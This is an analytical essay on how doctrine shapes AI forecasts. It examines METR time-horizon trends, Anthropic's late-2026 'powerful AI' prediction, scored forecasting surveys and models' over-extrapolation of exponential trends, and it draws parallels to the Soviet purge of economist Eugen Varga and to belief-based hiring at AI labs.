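Anthropic said it expected "powerful AI" between late 2026 and early 2027, a window that has now opened. This is a forecast, so it can turn out right or wrong, unlike OpenAI's research goals. The date is based on the scaling doctrine, which is only the belief that AI will keep improving. Forecasters have to calculate a month and year from that belief, and their convictions can influence each step.

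### From a trend to a date

Forecasters usually fit a trend to some measure of AI ability, assume that the trend will continue, and then decide what level of the measure amounts to the ability they care about. The most popular measure is the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Working mostly at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, they timed skilled people on a set of tasks, gave the same tasks to AI models, and fitted a curve to each model's successes and failures:

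success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the success rate is 50%.

In late 2025 the trend pointed to a horizon of 16 hours by the end of 2026, with 80% success on three-hour tasks. Those two figures make b about 0.83. On that curve, the model would succeed 90% of the time at tasks of just over an hour and 99% of the time at tasks of about four minutes. Few people would trust the curve that far out, but it shows how a model with a 16-hour horizon could still fail at many short tasks.

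A model's measured time horizon depends heavily on which tasks the researchers choose. On METR's tasks, Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. *WeirdML Time Horizons* puts the same model at about 38 hours on a different set of machine-learning problems. To claim that AI is improving exponentially, a forecaster also needs a scale on which every step is equally large, like degrees on a thermometer, and Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no such scale. Task length in hours may not be one, because the step from one-hour to two-hour tasks may be much easier or harder than the step from one-month to two-month tasks.

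Forecasters must then choose a doubling time for the horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019, with signs of a recent speed-up. Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). By November 2026, METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), put it at 3.6 months. The table starts from the longest horizon METR had measured in January 2026, about five hours.

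| Doubling time | Whose estimate | Horizon at end of 2026 | Horizon at end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | Kwa and colleagues, for 2019–2025 | 16 hours | 54 hours |
| 5.5 months | Kokotajlo, before April 2026 | 23 hours | 103 hours |
| 4 months | Kokotajlo, April 2026 | 40 hours | 320 hours |
| 3.6 months | Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026 | 50 hours | 508 hours |

The fastest estimate gives a figure about three times that of the slowest after one year and more than nine times after two. Every row also assumes that the trend continues, and doctrine affects the forecast mainly through this assumption. A trend line can't show whether a breakthrough or a plateau is coming, so the forecaster has to judge how likely each is, and someone who regards scaling as settled has little reason to widen the range.

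The last step is to decide what horizon an AI needs before it can, for example, replace a lab's programmers. Kokotajlo had required 80% success on tasks that take a person three years. In April 2026 he cut the requirement to one-year tasks because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With a four-month doubling time, that judgement brings the forecast date forward by about six months.

Real work is messier than test tasks, so forecasters also need to shorten the time horizons measured on tests. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, halves METR's horizons to estimate what models can do on engineering inside a lab. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks the reduction should be far larger. He compared a projected horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success for September 2026 with data that OpenAI and Google had published on their own use of AI.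 The equivalent horizon was about 12 minutes inside OpenAI and about nine minutes inside Google.

Halving the time horizon delays a forecast by one doubling time, or four months. A gap as large as the one Naam found at OpenAI would delay it by more than two years, and longer if the gap is widening, as he believes. The comparison may be unfair to the AI because researchers sometimes give it tasks that nobody could complete, an objection Naam discusses. But two forecasters could agree on every point of METR's graph and still disagree by years about when AI will replace engineers.

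### What Anthropic predicted

In March 2025 Anthropic sent the White House its recommendations for an AI action plan, and wrote in a post about them that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". The definition of powerful AI came from *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei's October 2024 essay, which summarized it as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Such a system would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to prove unsolved theorems and write difficult software from scratch. It would use a computer as a remote employee does and work alone on tasks for hours, days or weeks. Its owner could run millions of copies, each at 10 to 100 times human speed.

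In late 2025, Greenblatt examined the prediction in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* and found that Anthropic had expressed it with different degrees of confidence. In Amodei's essay, he thought powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" but might take much longer. Anthropic's submission to the government anticipated that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Anthropic's post attributed its forecast to the essay but replaced "could" with "expect". Anthropic may have become more confident or merely edited the wording for style, but anyone who read only the post would have taken a possibility for an expectation.

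None of the versions gave a probability for the date. The submission also stated flatly that powerful AI would be built during the current administration, which ends in January 2029. Greenblatt thought this implied a confidence of perhaps 80%. He assumed Anthropic meant about 50% for the early 2027 date.

Amodei also made a shorter-term forecast that was easier to check. In March 2025 he predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and that it may be writing nearly all code after twelve months. Greenblatt concluded that the first part had not come true by September 2025, though he called the situation complicated and thought AI probably wrote most of the code Anthropic's staff were adding to its software. AI now writes most of the code at the leading labs, so Amodei was right about the direction but too early on the date. The second part is hard to score because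 "may" allows for either outcome.

Even a correct forecast of this kind would reveal little about powerful AI. AI may write many lines of code without saving programmers much time, and Anthropic's employees were reporting speed-ups of only 20–40% when Greenblatt wrote. Anthropic could have published intermediate forecasts more relevant to its date for powerful AI, such as the length of tasks its models would complete by mid-2026, but Greenblatt could find none.

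### Greenblatt's test and his 6%

Greenblatt therefore wrote a test himself. He reasoned that AI fitting Amodei's description should be able to do three things:

- carry out AI research and development with almost no human help, at least as fast as people would
- do nearly all the remote scientific research of any given company or laboratory in most of the relevant fields
- do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

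If AI is obviously incapable of all three at the start of July 2027, the forecast has failed. He chose that date because he read "early 2027" generously, as the first half of the year. He thought the first ability was the easiest to judge, at least for people inside the labs.

Greenblatt then asked what would have to happen in 2026 for powerful AI to arrive in March 2027. He compressed the *AI 2027* timeline to 60% of its length. In the resulting timeline, AI would complete most two-week engineering tasks by June 2026, most tasks that take many months by September, and all of a lab's research engineering by December. Anthropic never endorsed this reconstruction, but Greenblatt invited corrections, and intermediate milestones like these let people change their minds sooner.

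Greenblatt put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%. His main reason was that the trend in task length reached only 16-hour tasks, far short of the months-long tasks on the path to powerful AI. He also thought METR's tasks were cleaner than real work, and that METR had compared models with good engineers rather than a lab's best. The last few skills needed for full automation, he thought, might be especially hard to train. Making engineers ten times faster might speed up AI progress by only about 70%, because progress also depends on other things. He thought powerful AI might still be one to four years away after AI had taken over engineering.

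He took several objections seriously. Labs might find better ways to train AI by trial and error, or an unexpected breakthrough might beat the trend, though he thought breakthroughs that large happened about once a decade. He had more sympathy for people who distrusted the trend itself. Eighteen months earlier, AI could barely do software tasks on its own, and now it was decent at them, so another eighteen months might be enough. He conceded that people had only been using the time-horizon trend to make predictions for a short time, and that they may have noticed it partly because it looked so regular.

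### The score in December 2026

The main forecast can't be settled before July 2027, but success would be much stronger evidence for Anthropic's view than failure would be against it. If powerful AI fails to arrive, Greenblatt's 6% would get a Brier score of 0.004, far better than the 0.25 for the 50% he attributed to Anthropic. But failure had a 94% chance under his forecast and a 50% chance under the other, so by Bayes' rule it would favor his view by less than two to one. Success would favor Anthropic's view by about eight to one.

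AI has progressed faster than the trend Greenblatt relied on. Kinniment and colleagues reported that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours, less than one doubling above the 16 hours he had expected by the end of the year. But METR had moved to a new, harder set of tasks, so the two figures aren't quite comparable. The models might well have scored higher on the old tasks, in which case the trend underestimated progress by more than this comparison shows.

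Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, ran into the same difficulty. In January 2026 she forecast a median horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. By March she had decided that this was much too conservative, because Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The November figure of 27 hours is very close to her original median, but it was measured on different tasks. A forecast can't be scored cleanly when the measure changes before the forecast comes due, even for good reasons.

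Anthropic's forecast looks best in mathematics. Amodei's definition included proving unsolved theorems, which AI now does at the highest level. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. *Live Science* reported that month, in "Why would you ruin your career?", that about 10,000 AI agents had found the proof in 88 hours.

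AI is weaker at work that requires judgement and has no automatic check, including much research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reported that agents inside OpenAI were taking on longer research tasks by August 2026 but rarely did high-level planning. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from a research group's daily work, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee.

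The most direct evidence comes from tests of Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's two strongest public releases. METR (2026) thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain. That falls short of both Greenblatt's test and the path he had sketched, in which AI would already have taken over all research engineering.

Labs have stronger models than the ones they release, so outsiders should be careful about concluding too much from released models. METR studied how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that mattered most to METR's conclusions. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarized the published part as showing progress at roughly twice the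 earlier pace, and thought a simple extrapolation put AI that improves itself without people less than a year away.

In April 2026, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt raised his estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. He also expected that AI would soon complete easy-to-check software tasks that take a person years. The revision was consistent with his earlier written statement that faster progress would shorten his timelines.

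Amodei's view shifted less visibly. At Davos in January 2026, he predicted AI at the level of Nobel laureates across several fields within one to two years. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND, describe this as a reaffirmation of his earlier date. But the end of that range is January 2028, most of a year later than his previous latest date. In May, another Anthropic co-founder, Jack Clark, wrote in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) that he had come "reluctantly" to the view that AI research would soon run from end to end without people. Clark devoted most of the essay to evidence, which readers can check.

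On the public evidence, Anthropic's forecast will probably not pass Greenblatt's test by July 2027, but 6% now looks too low as a measure of how close it would come. Anthropic predicted how fast AI would improve at tasks with checkable answers better than most of its critics did, but it was probably too quick to assume that everything else would follow.

### How outsiders have done

Many outsiders have made the opposite mistake from Anthropic and expected AI progress to come later than it did. The best recent record comes from a survey by the website AI Digest, which asked 421 people around the end of 2024 to forecast AI progress in 2025. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, helped score the answers.

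| Question | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research problems (human expert baseline = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing real software bugs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
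| Americans calling technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters predicted most of the test scores well but did badly on revenue. They underestimated it by almost half, even though they were far more optimistic about AI than the general public. Some of the error came from an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI calculated that growth of two to three times a year from the correct figure would still have given at most about $19 billion. The forecasters also overestimated how much the public would worry about AI, so their skill at predicting test scores evidently didn't help them much in predicting AI's consequences.

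They did worse still on questions about risk. The survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its models. The median forecaster gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for AI acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. All three ratings rose, so the average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to judge skill, and OpenAI sets the ratings itself. The largest error was the 30% estimate. Forecasters had doubted that AI would give useful help to people with little training, and Epoch AI notes that expert biologists and superforecasters (people with outstanding records on general questions) made the same mistake in another study.

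The most important comparison for judging the scaling doctrine was between people who expected machines to overtake humans before 2030 and people who expected it later. The first group predicted higher test scores, but the two groups were about equally accurate, with the second slightly ahead by a margin that could easily be chance. Believers and doubters can therefore agree on next year's scores but disagree on what the scores mean, and accuracy over one year won't show which group is right about the next ten years.

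Longer-range forecasts have more consistently underestimated the pace of progress. Cotra's 2020 report, known as Bio Anchors, estimated that computing power would suffice for human-level AI around 2050. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes most of the error to her estimate of algorithmic progress. She expected better algorithms to make training about 30% more efficient each year, whereas later estimates put the gain at 200%. Including growth in computing power, she projected that AI's effective resources would grow 3.6-fold a year, but they grew 10.7-fold. A trillion-fold increase takes about 22 years at the first rate and under 12 at the second. Cotra had acknowledged spending the least time on algorithms. Despite this weak long-range forecast, she made an excellent short-range one, placing third of the 421 in the 2025 survey.

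Other outsiders moved the same way. Between 2022 and 2023, the median date for machines outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 in a large survey of AI researchers. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median for a somewhat easier version of AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to 2033 in early 2026. A few revisions in one direction can be bad luck, but forecasters who can predict the direction of their next revision should already have made it. These groups seem to have made the opposite mistake from the labs by giving too little weight to a clear trend.

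Kokotajlo's group has revised its forecasts both later and earlier, which is a good sign. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because the group had become less optimistic about AI speeding up AI research. In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his own median from late 2029 to mid-2028. He judged that events were moving at about 65% of the speed in *AI 2027*.

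In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of experts how likely AI was to solve one of the million-dollar mathematics problems by 2040. Sarma and colleagues report that one quarter of the experts gave 81% and another quarter gave 30%. Given the Navier–Stokes result, the 81% forecast has a Brier score of 0.04 and the 30% forecast has a score of 0.49. In the institute's earlier Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and specialists debated the dangers of AI for months and still disagreed substantially at the end. More discussion doesn't seem to be enough to settle disagreements when people start from different ideas about which trends matter.

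### Whether lab staff forecast better

Nobody appears to have published data showing whether lab staff forecast AI progress better than outsiders. The comparison would require probabilities from both groups on the same questions, recorded at the same time. Epoch AI sorted the survey's forecasters by timeline, not by employer. Sarma and colleagues cite an older analysis of 95 AI predictions that found experts' forecasts indistinguishable from those of non-experts, but those predictions were mostly informal guesses made long before the present labs existed.

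Lab employees should have an advantage in forecasting AI progress, because they use models months before the public does and know how much computing power the next one will have. As with OpenAI's two dates, this should help more with the next few months than with later years. But they also have money and reputation invested in fast progress.

It is also unclear whose forecast an official date represents. Greenblatt knew of nobody at Anthropic except Amodei and Clark whose timelines were as short as the company's, although he thought many others there expected powerful AI only somewhat later. Sarma and colleagues observe that people who have similar training, work in the same organizations and see the same data often reach very different conclusions. If a company publishes only its leaders' date, outsiders who score that date learn nothing about how accurate the staff's forecasts were.

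Outside forecasters can also absorb the labs' convictions without seeing the evidence for them. In April, Kokotajlo gave a little weight to lab researchers he respects, who were insisting in public and in private that automated AI research would come even sooner than he thought. That's reasonable, since they may know something he doesn't. But if the labs then cite his move to earlier dates as independent support, they are counting their own researchers' opinion twice.

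### AI models as forecasters

Labs may increasingly ask their own models to forecast. Outside the labs, language models have already drafted most of the RAND review, while researchers directed, checked and revised the text. An AI forecaster has no salary or shares to protect, so a lab might hope it would be free of the company's doctrine.

*Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) gives a reason for caution. The researchers tested 29 models on series whose growth accelerates and may then suddenly stop, such as epidemics, house prices and hyperinflation. Each forecast was a range rather than a single number, including, for example, a value with an estimated 90% chance of being too high. The researchers scored the whole range with a measure that in effect calculates a Brier score at every possible threshold and adds the results.

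They then compared each model's accuracy with its general capability, using a rank correlation that runs from +1, when more capable models are always more accurate, to −1, when they are always less accurate. The correlation was −0.62 on simulated epidemics that grew exponentially until the authorities intervened, but +0.61 when steady growth broke down in the same way, so sudden reversals alone did not explain the negative correlation. The more capable models were better at detecting accelerating growth and projected it further upwards, so they missed by more when it ended.

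The result also held for real measles outbreaks in the United States, across all 35 seasons from 1928 to 1962. More capable models forecast better two weeks ahead (+0.64) and worse 20 weeks ahead (−0.41). In one case the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 figures from Brazil's hyperinflation in the 1980s. Its written reasoning included the possibility that a currency reform would stabilize prices, followed by "But following the trend", and its central estimate was about seven million times too high.

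On yes-or-no questions about a simulated strategy game, more capable models did better (+0.45), but on matching questions that asked for a range of values far into the future, they did worse (−0.42). The usual tests of AI forecasters would miss this decline because they use yes-or-no questions, where a forecast on the wrong side of the threshold gets the same penalty however far past it the forecast goes. A lab that tested its models only on such questions could pick the worst one for planning a data center.

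Telling the models that the trend "may or may not continue" didn't improve their forecasts of COVID-19 or hyperinflation. Naming the country and start date of a COVID-19 outbreak did help, and the more capable models again forecast better than the less capable ones, but naming the hyperinflation episode didn't help. The researchers chose several of their real examples because growth had broken down, so the study can't show how often models would make this error in practice. AI companies have also released more capable models since.

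Time horizons, revenue and computing power all fit the pattern that caused trouble, because they have grown exponentially and a shortage of money, chips or electricity could interrupt them. If a lab asks its best model how capable AI will be in 2029, the model may simply extend the curve, and its answer may look like independent support for the scaling doctrine. But the lab can't correct for this by lowering every AI forecast. AI progress sped up in 2026, and a model that followed the recent trend aggressively might well have beaten the human forecasters who expected a slowdown.

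## Which opinions are excluded and who leaves

Unlike an AI model that forecasts for a lab, the lab's staff can lose their jobs. The range of opinion among them can narrow in two ways. Some conclusions become risky to publish, so the people who reach them soften them or keep quiet. Other people never join, or leave, because their views differ from the lab's.

An organization can look united from outside because its doubters stay silent or because they have left. Silent doubters can speak up again as soon as it is safe, but those who left have to be replaced. The Soviet Union had both problems within about three years, when the Communist Party turned against its leading expert on Western economies.

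### Varga's forecast and the campaign against it

Eugen Varga, a Hungarian economist, had little history of defying the party. He had been finance commissar in the short-lived revolutionary government of 1919 before moving to Moscow. From 1927 he ran the Institute of World Economy and World Politics, which became the main Soviet center for studying capitalist economies. *Soviet Views on Capitalism* (1956), a secret CIA study of what Soviet experts thought about the West, repeats Leon Trotsky's joke that Varga would prove statistically that a cloud looked like a camel or a fish, whichever the prince preferred.

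Even before the war, passing on unwelcome facts was difficult. Stalin reportedly complained that the economic intelligence he received was propaganda. Varga's researchers are said to have responded by sending quotations from capitalist publications, with a warning that they were "bourgeois propaganda".

During the war the party's Central Committee asked Varga to analyze how the fighting was changing capitalism. He finished his book in December 1945 and published it in 1946. Soviet doctrine held that capitalism was heading for collapse, that big monopolies controlled capitalist governments, and that capitalist countries would eventually fight one another. Varga still expected deep crises in the long run, but he argued that wartime governments had learned to direct their economies, sometimes against the wishes of individual monopolies, and would keep more control in peacetime than they had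 before the war. The historian Evans points out in *Debate in the Soviet Union* that this left open the possibility that capitalism could evolve peacefully into socialism.

Varga also made testable forecasts. He expected the United States, Canada and the neutral countries to prosper for two or three years and then have an ordinary crisis of overproduction. He thought a major worldwide depression was at least ten years away, because Europe and Asia first had to rebuild. The United States had a mild recession in 1948–49, and no great depression followed in the next ten years. If anything, Varga was too pessimistic about capitalism, since the depression he expected later did not come in the 1960s either.

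In May 1947 some twenty scholars spent three days discussing Varga's book. Their chairman, Konstantin Ostrovityanov, ran a less prestigious institute, and he assured them that Varga was not on trial. The critics focused on Varga's account of how capitalism worked and paid little attention to when he expected a depression. Doctrine allowed for a depression ten years away, but not for a government that could manage capitalism and so might prevent one altogether. This was a bad subject to put off limits, because economists who can't discuss what causes depressions have no good way to predict them.

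Varga conceded a point about Eastern Europe but held to his other views. He told his critics that it would be dishonest to admit to a mistake he did not believe he had made. Strumilin, who had once insisted that the five-year plan's figures were not forecasts, was among the few who partly defended him.

The discussion ended without agreement. Varga's institute had the country's best-known forecasters of the capitalist world. In the autumn of 1947 party authorities merged it into Ostrovityanov's, and they closed its journal at the end of the year. According to Evans, the merged institute came under Gosplan, the state planning agency, at the request of Gosplan's chairman, Nikolai Voznesensky, who had called ideas like Varga's "nonsense" in a book.

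In 1948 the new institute spent four of its five major sessions on capitalism largely denouncing Varga and his colleagues. Many of the colleagues recanted and then attacked one another. The department that collected statistics on capitalist business conditions lost its entire staff. Varga gave way on a few small points, but in October he went further than before and argued that American strength made a war between capitalist countries very unlikely. Ostrovityanov warned him that stubbornness had led to "sorrowful consequences" in the party's history.

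Varga recanted in March 1949, adding "better late than never". But the CIA analysts noticed that he did not withdraw his forecast about the depression or his doubts about war.

### Soviet forecasts after Varga

The merged institute published no scholarly work on capitalism in 1948 and only one in 1951. The party had removed the qualified staff and frightened those who might have replaced them, so the department for business conditions could not find anyone qualified to analyze the material it had collected and produced nothing that year.

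Even work on history was risky. L. A. Mendelson, one of Varga's former colleagues, wrote a long Marxist study of economic crises in the nineteenth century. The institute's staff revised it carefully and Ostrovityanov praised it, but in 1950 *Pravda*, the party newspaper, said it contained "serious errors", apparently because Mendelson had described capitalism's progressive side too favorably. The book's editor lost his post as a head of department.

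Soviet economists learned to write forecasts that nobody could hold against them. One compared the American recession of 1949 with the crash of 1929 but avoided giving a date for the great depression to come. The most precise prediction of capitalism's final collapse that the CIA found, from 1952, put it in the second half of the twentieth century. I. A. Trakhtenberg, who had shared Varga's heresies, now wrote that each capitalist crisis lasted longer than the one before, which implied that the next would be the worst in history. The inflated Soviet figure for American unemployment fell from 18 million in 1949 to 12 million in 1953, so readers who followed the numbers could see that the American economy was getting stronger.

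The CIA concluded that Stalin was extremely unlikely to have received an accurate, objective appraisal of foreign economies, even if he had wanted one. Its analysts had only published Soviet writings, from which they inferred that secret reports by people under the same pressure could not have been very different.

They thought that Soviet intelligence gave Stalin excellent figures on Western industrial and military production, but that almost nobody could safely tell him what the figures meant. They also thought that after 1949 he almost certainly never seriously expected a major depression in the West. It is therefore hard to show that the silence caused any particular bad decision.

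The damage outlasted the penalties. After Stalin died in 1953, the new leaders demanded precise, quantitative answers about the effects of Western rearmament, but the CIA found that the studies needed to provide them did not exist. The Academy of Sciences set up a new institute on modern capitalism in 1955 and revived Varga's old one under another name in 1957. Varga received a Lenin Prize in 1963 and published his last book in 1964, defending the views he had recanted.

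### Whether doctrine was the cause

In this account, Varga reached a forbidden conclusion and the party punished him for it. The historian Kyung Deok Roh, working from Russian archives, instead attributes the punishment to factional rivalry and hostility to the ethnic and generational backgrounds of Varga's group. Roh argues that Stalin never seriously questioned the group's conclusions.

*스탈린 시대에 대한 새로운 해석* (김, 2020), a Korean review of Roh's book *Stalin's Economic Advisors*, reports that the attacks began in 1941, before the Cold War, and came from Russian chauvinists around Andrei Zhdanov, a senior party leader. Stalin protected Varga and kept relying on his economists after their institute had closed. Roh finds that Stalin and other leaders wanted practical analysis and usually pushed the economists to be less rigid in their ideology. The economists worried most about competition from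 other institutes.

Some details in Evans fit this reading. Varga's journal had printed several chapters of the book in 1944 and 1945 without causing trouble. The charges against him in 1949 included "cosmopolitan" mistakes, and "cosmopolitan" was by then a common code word for Jewish. But the historian Julie Hessler objected that Roh lacks direct documentary proof and separates Stalin too neatly from Zhdanov's faction. Kim thinks the evidence is sufficient and that historians rarely get anything more direct.

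Other facts fit Roh's account poorly. By the time Varga recanted, Zhdanov had been dead for months and Voznesensky had just lost his posts, so the pressure continued after its two most prominent sponsors were gone. In 1952 Stalin himself rejected two of Varga's ideas in print, insisting that wars between capitalist countries were still inevitable and that monopolies controlled the capitalist state. Stalin may have written this for public effect, but Soviet economists could hardly disregard it.

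If doctrine caused the fall of Varga's institute, an economist from his background who reached orthodox conclusions would have been safe, and relaxing the doctrine would have restored honest forecasts. If rivalry was the cause, doctrine was only a pretext, and his enemies would have found another charge. Based on the archives, rivalry and prejudice are the more convincing explanation for the institute's fall. Doctrine better explains what economists wrote afterwards, since *Pravda* attacked Mendelson over the content of a history book.

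The same confusion could arise in a lab. Suppose a researcher who doubts that scaling will continue loses a fight over computing power. The manager may have wanted the chips for another team, but colleagues may conclude that doubting scaling is bad for a career. To find out if the researcher's doubts played a part, an investigator could check whether researchers who believed in scaling also lost such fights.

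### How hiring produces agreement

The range of opinion can also narrow without anyone being attacked. Van den Steen's 2005 economics working paper, *On the Origin of Shared Beliefs (and Corporate Culture)*, starts from the fact that people often disagree about which course of action will work. When success depends on choosing correctly, people prefer colleagues who share their beliefs, because they expect them to "do the right thing".

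A simplified version shows how strong this preference can be. A research director is hiring somebody who will choose between two approaches, only one of which will work. The director is 90% sure that it is scaling. From the director's point of view, a candidate who would choose scaling has a 90% chance of success and a candidate who would choose the alternative has a 10% chance, so the first looks far better at the job. In general:

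advantage of hiring a believer = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

Here p is the director's confidence. When p is 90%, the advantage is 80 percentage points, but at 55% it is only 10. The candidates can do the same calculation, so a doubter will prefer to work elsewhere. Everyone in this example is honest and tolerant and just wants the work to succeed.

The published article, *On the origin of shared beliefs (and corporate culture)* (Van den Steen, 2010), adds a third process, in which managers direct what people learn together. A manager who chooses the experiments also chooses which evidence everyone sees. The model predicts that agreement will be strongest among a firm's key people. It also predicts more agreement in long-established, successful firms, provided that staff have real choices to make and the boss has strong beliefs. Frontier labs are young, but otherwise they fit this description well.

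Van den Steen also shows how a shared belief can survive turnover, because the people who choose the replacements apply the same test as before. He warns that strong cultures may be linked to good performance because success produces the culture. If the most successful labs are full of people who believe in scaling, that alone doesn't show that the belief caused the labs' success.

Some arithmetic shows how much a hiring filter can do. Give every AI researcher a score for belief in scaling, and suppose that the scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 20. If only people above some cutoff join a lab, the average inside is:

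average inside = 50 + 20 × (height of the standard bell curve at z ÷ share of people above z)

Here z is the distance from the mean to the cutoff in standard deviations. For a cutoff of 60, z is 0.5, the height is 0.352 and the share is 0.309, so the average inside is about 73.

| Who joins | Share of the field | Average belief inside | Standard deviation inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | 50 | 20 |
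| People above 40 | 69% | 60 | 14 |
| People above 50 | 50% | 66 | 12 |
| People above 60 | 31% | 73 | 10 |
| People above 70 | 16% | 81 | 9 |

With a cutoff of 60, the average is 23 points higher inside the lab than in the field, although nobody has changed their mind. The spread is also half as wide, so a newcomer at 62 is among the lab's biggest skeptics despite being more convinced than most of the field. If everyone below 65 then left, the lab would lose about a quarter of its staff and its average would rise to 77.

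Agreement inside a lab is weak evidence that the staff's shared belief is true. If a survey showed that nearly all of them believed in scaling, the result would be much the same whether scaling was about to continue or to stall, because many doubters would never have been hired or would already have left. The same goes for a skeptical university department that mostly hires skeptics.

Expertise could also explain a stronger belief in scaling inside labs. People who know more about the technology may be both more convinced of scaling and more likely to get jobs at labs, in which case the insiders' average forecast would be better informed than the field's. A lab could investigate by recording people's forecasts when they join and checking later whether the believers or the relative skeptics did better. Without such records, an outsider can't tell whether insiders' forecasts reflect expertise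 or the selection of people who already believe in scaling.

### OpenAI's economists

OpenAI employs economists to study how AI affects jobs and growth, where bad news could cost the company money. In 2025 *WIRED* reported that OpenAI had become more "guarded" about publishing the team's negative findings, and that at least two employees had left over it. One of them, Tom Cunningham, left in September. In his farewell message, quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, he described a tension between doing serious research and serving as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company.

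Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied in an internal message that the company should "build solutions" as well as publish research on hard subjects, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*. This is a reasonable ambition for a company that sells the technology it studies, but it could skew what the public sees if OpenAI holds back bad news until it has a solution.

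Suppose the economists reach ten findings, five reassuring and five worrying, and the company has a solution for only one of the worrying ones. If it publishes that one and the five reassuring findings, five of the six published findings are good news. All six may be accurate, but a reader who takes them as a fair sample will be too optimistic about AI's effect on the economy.

The evidence that OpenAI did this is limited, because the news stories about the dispute all draw on a single account in *WIRED*, which relied on unnamed sources. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* adds that the chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, reported to Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, who made his name in political damage control. It also cites the team's recent finding that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day. The reporting line gives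 an executive responsible for the company's reputation authority over its research on jobs, but it doesn't show that anyone changed a result.

Brundage made an earlier complaint of this kind when he left OpenAI in 2024, saying that the publishing constraints had "become too much". He explained that the company had become so prominent, and reviewed its publications from so many angles, that he found it hard to write about everything that mattered to him. Prominence alone can produce this kind of caution, without any doctrine about AI. *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* still calls OpenAI an exciting place for many kinds of work.

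Limits on publishing don't necessarily distort what a company's leaders hear, because they can read the unpublished findings. OpenAI's leaders may have had an honest picture of AI's effect on jobs throughout. Their own forecasts may suffer later if the economists who found the bad news leave. Cunningham left OpenAI for METR, where his work may still benefit the public.

### Leaving because scaling will fail, or because it will work

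Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, founded Meta's AI research lab in 2013 and became the company's best-known skeptic about language models. He argued for years that systems trained mainly to predict text would not reach human-level intelligence, because they learn too little about how the physical world behaves. He preferred "world models", which learn to predict what will happen in an environment. In November 2025, after Meta reorganized its AI work around a new superintelligence group, LeCun announced he was leaving to start a company that would build world models.

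LeCun criticized language models constantly while he worked at Meta, and he said that Meta would be a partner of his new company. His departure therefore looks less like silencing than like Van den Steen's self-sorting, in which a researcher and an employer disagree about what will work and each goes ahead without the other. Meta may also have been right about where to invest, because the mathematical proofs that AI produced in 2026 make strong claims about the limits of language models harder to defend than they were when he left. But Meta lost a senior person who had a reason to look for those limits, and it would have needed such a person more if the models had stalled.

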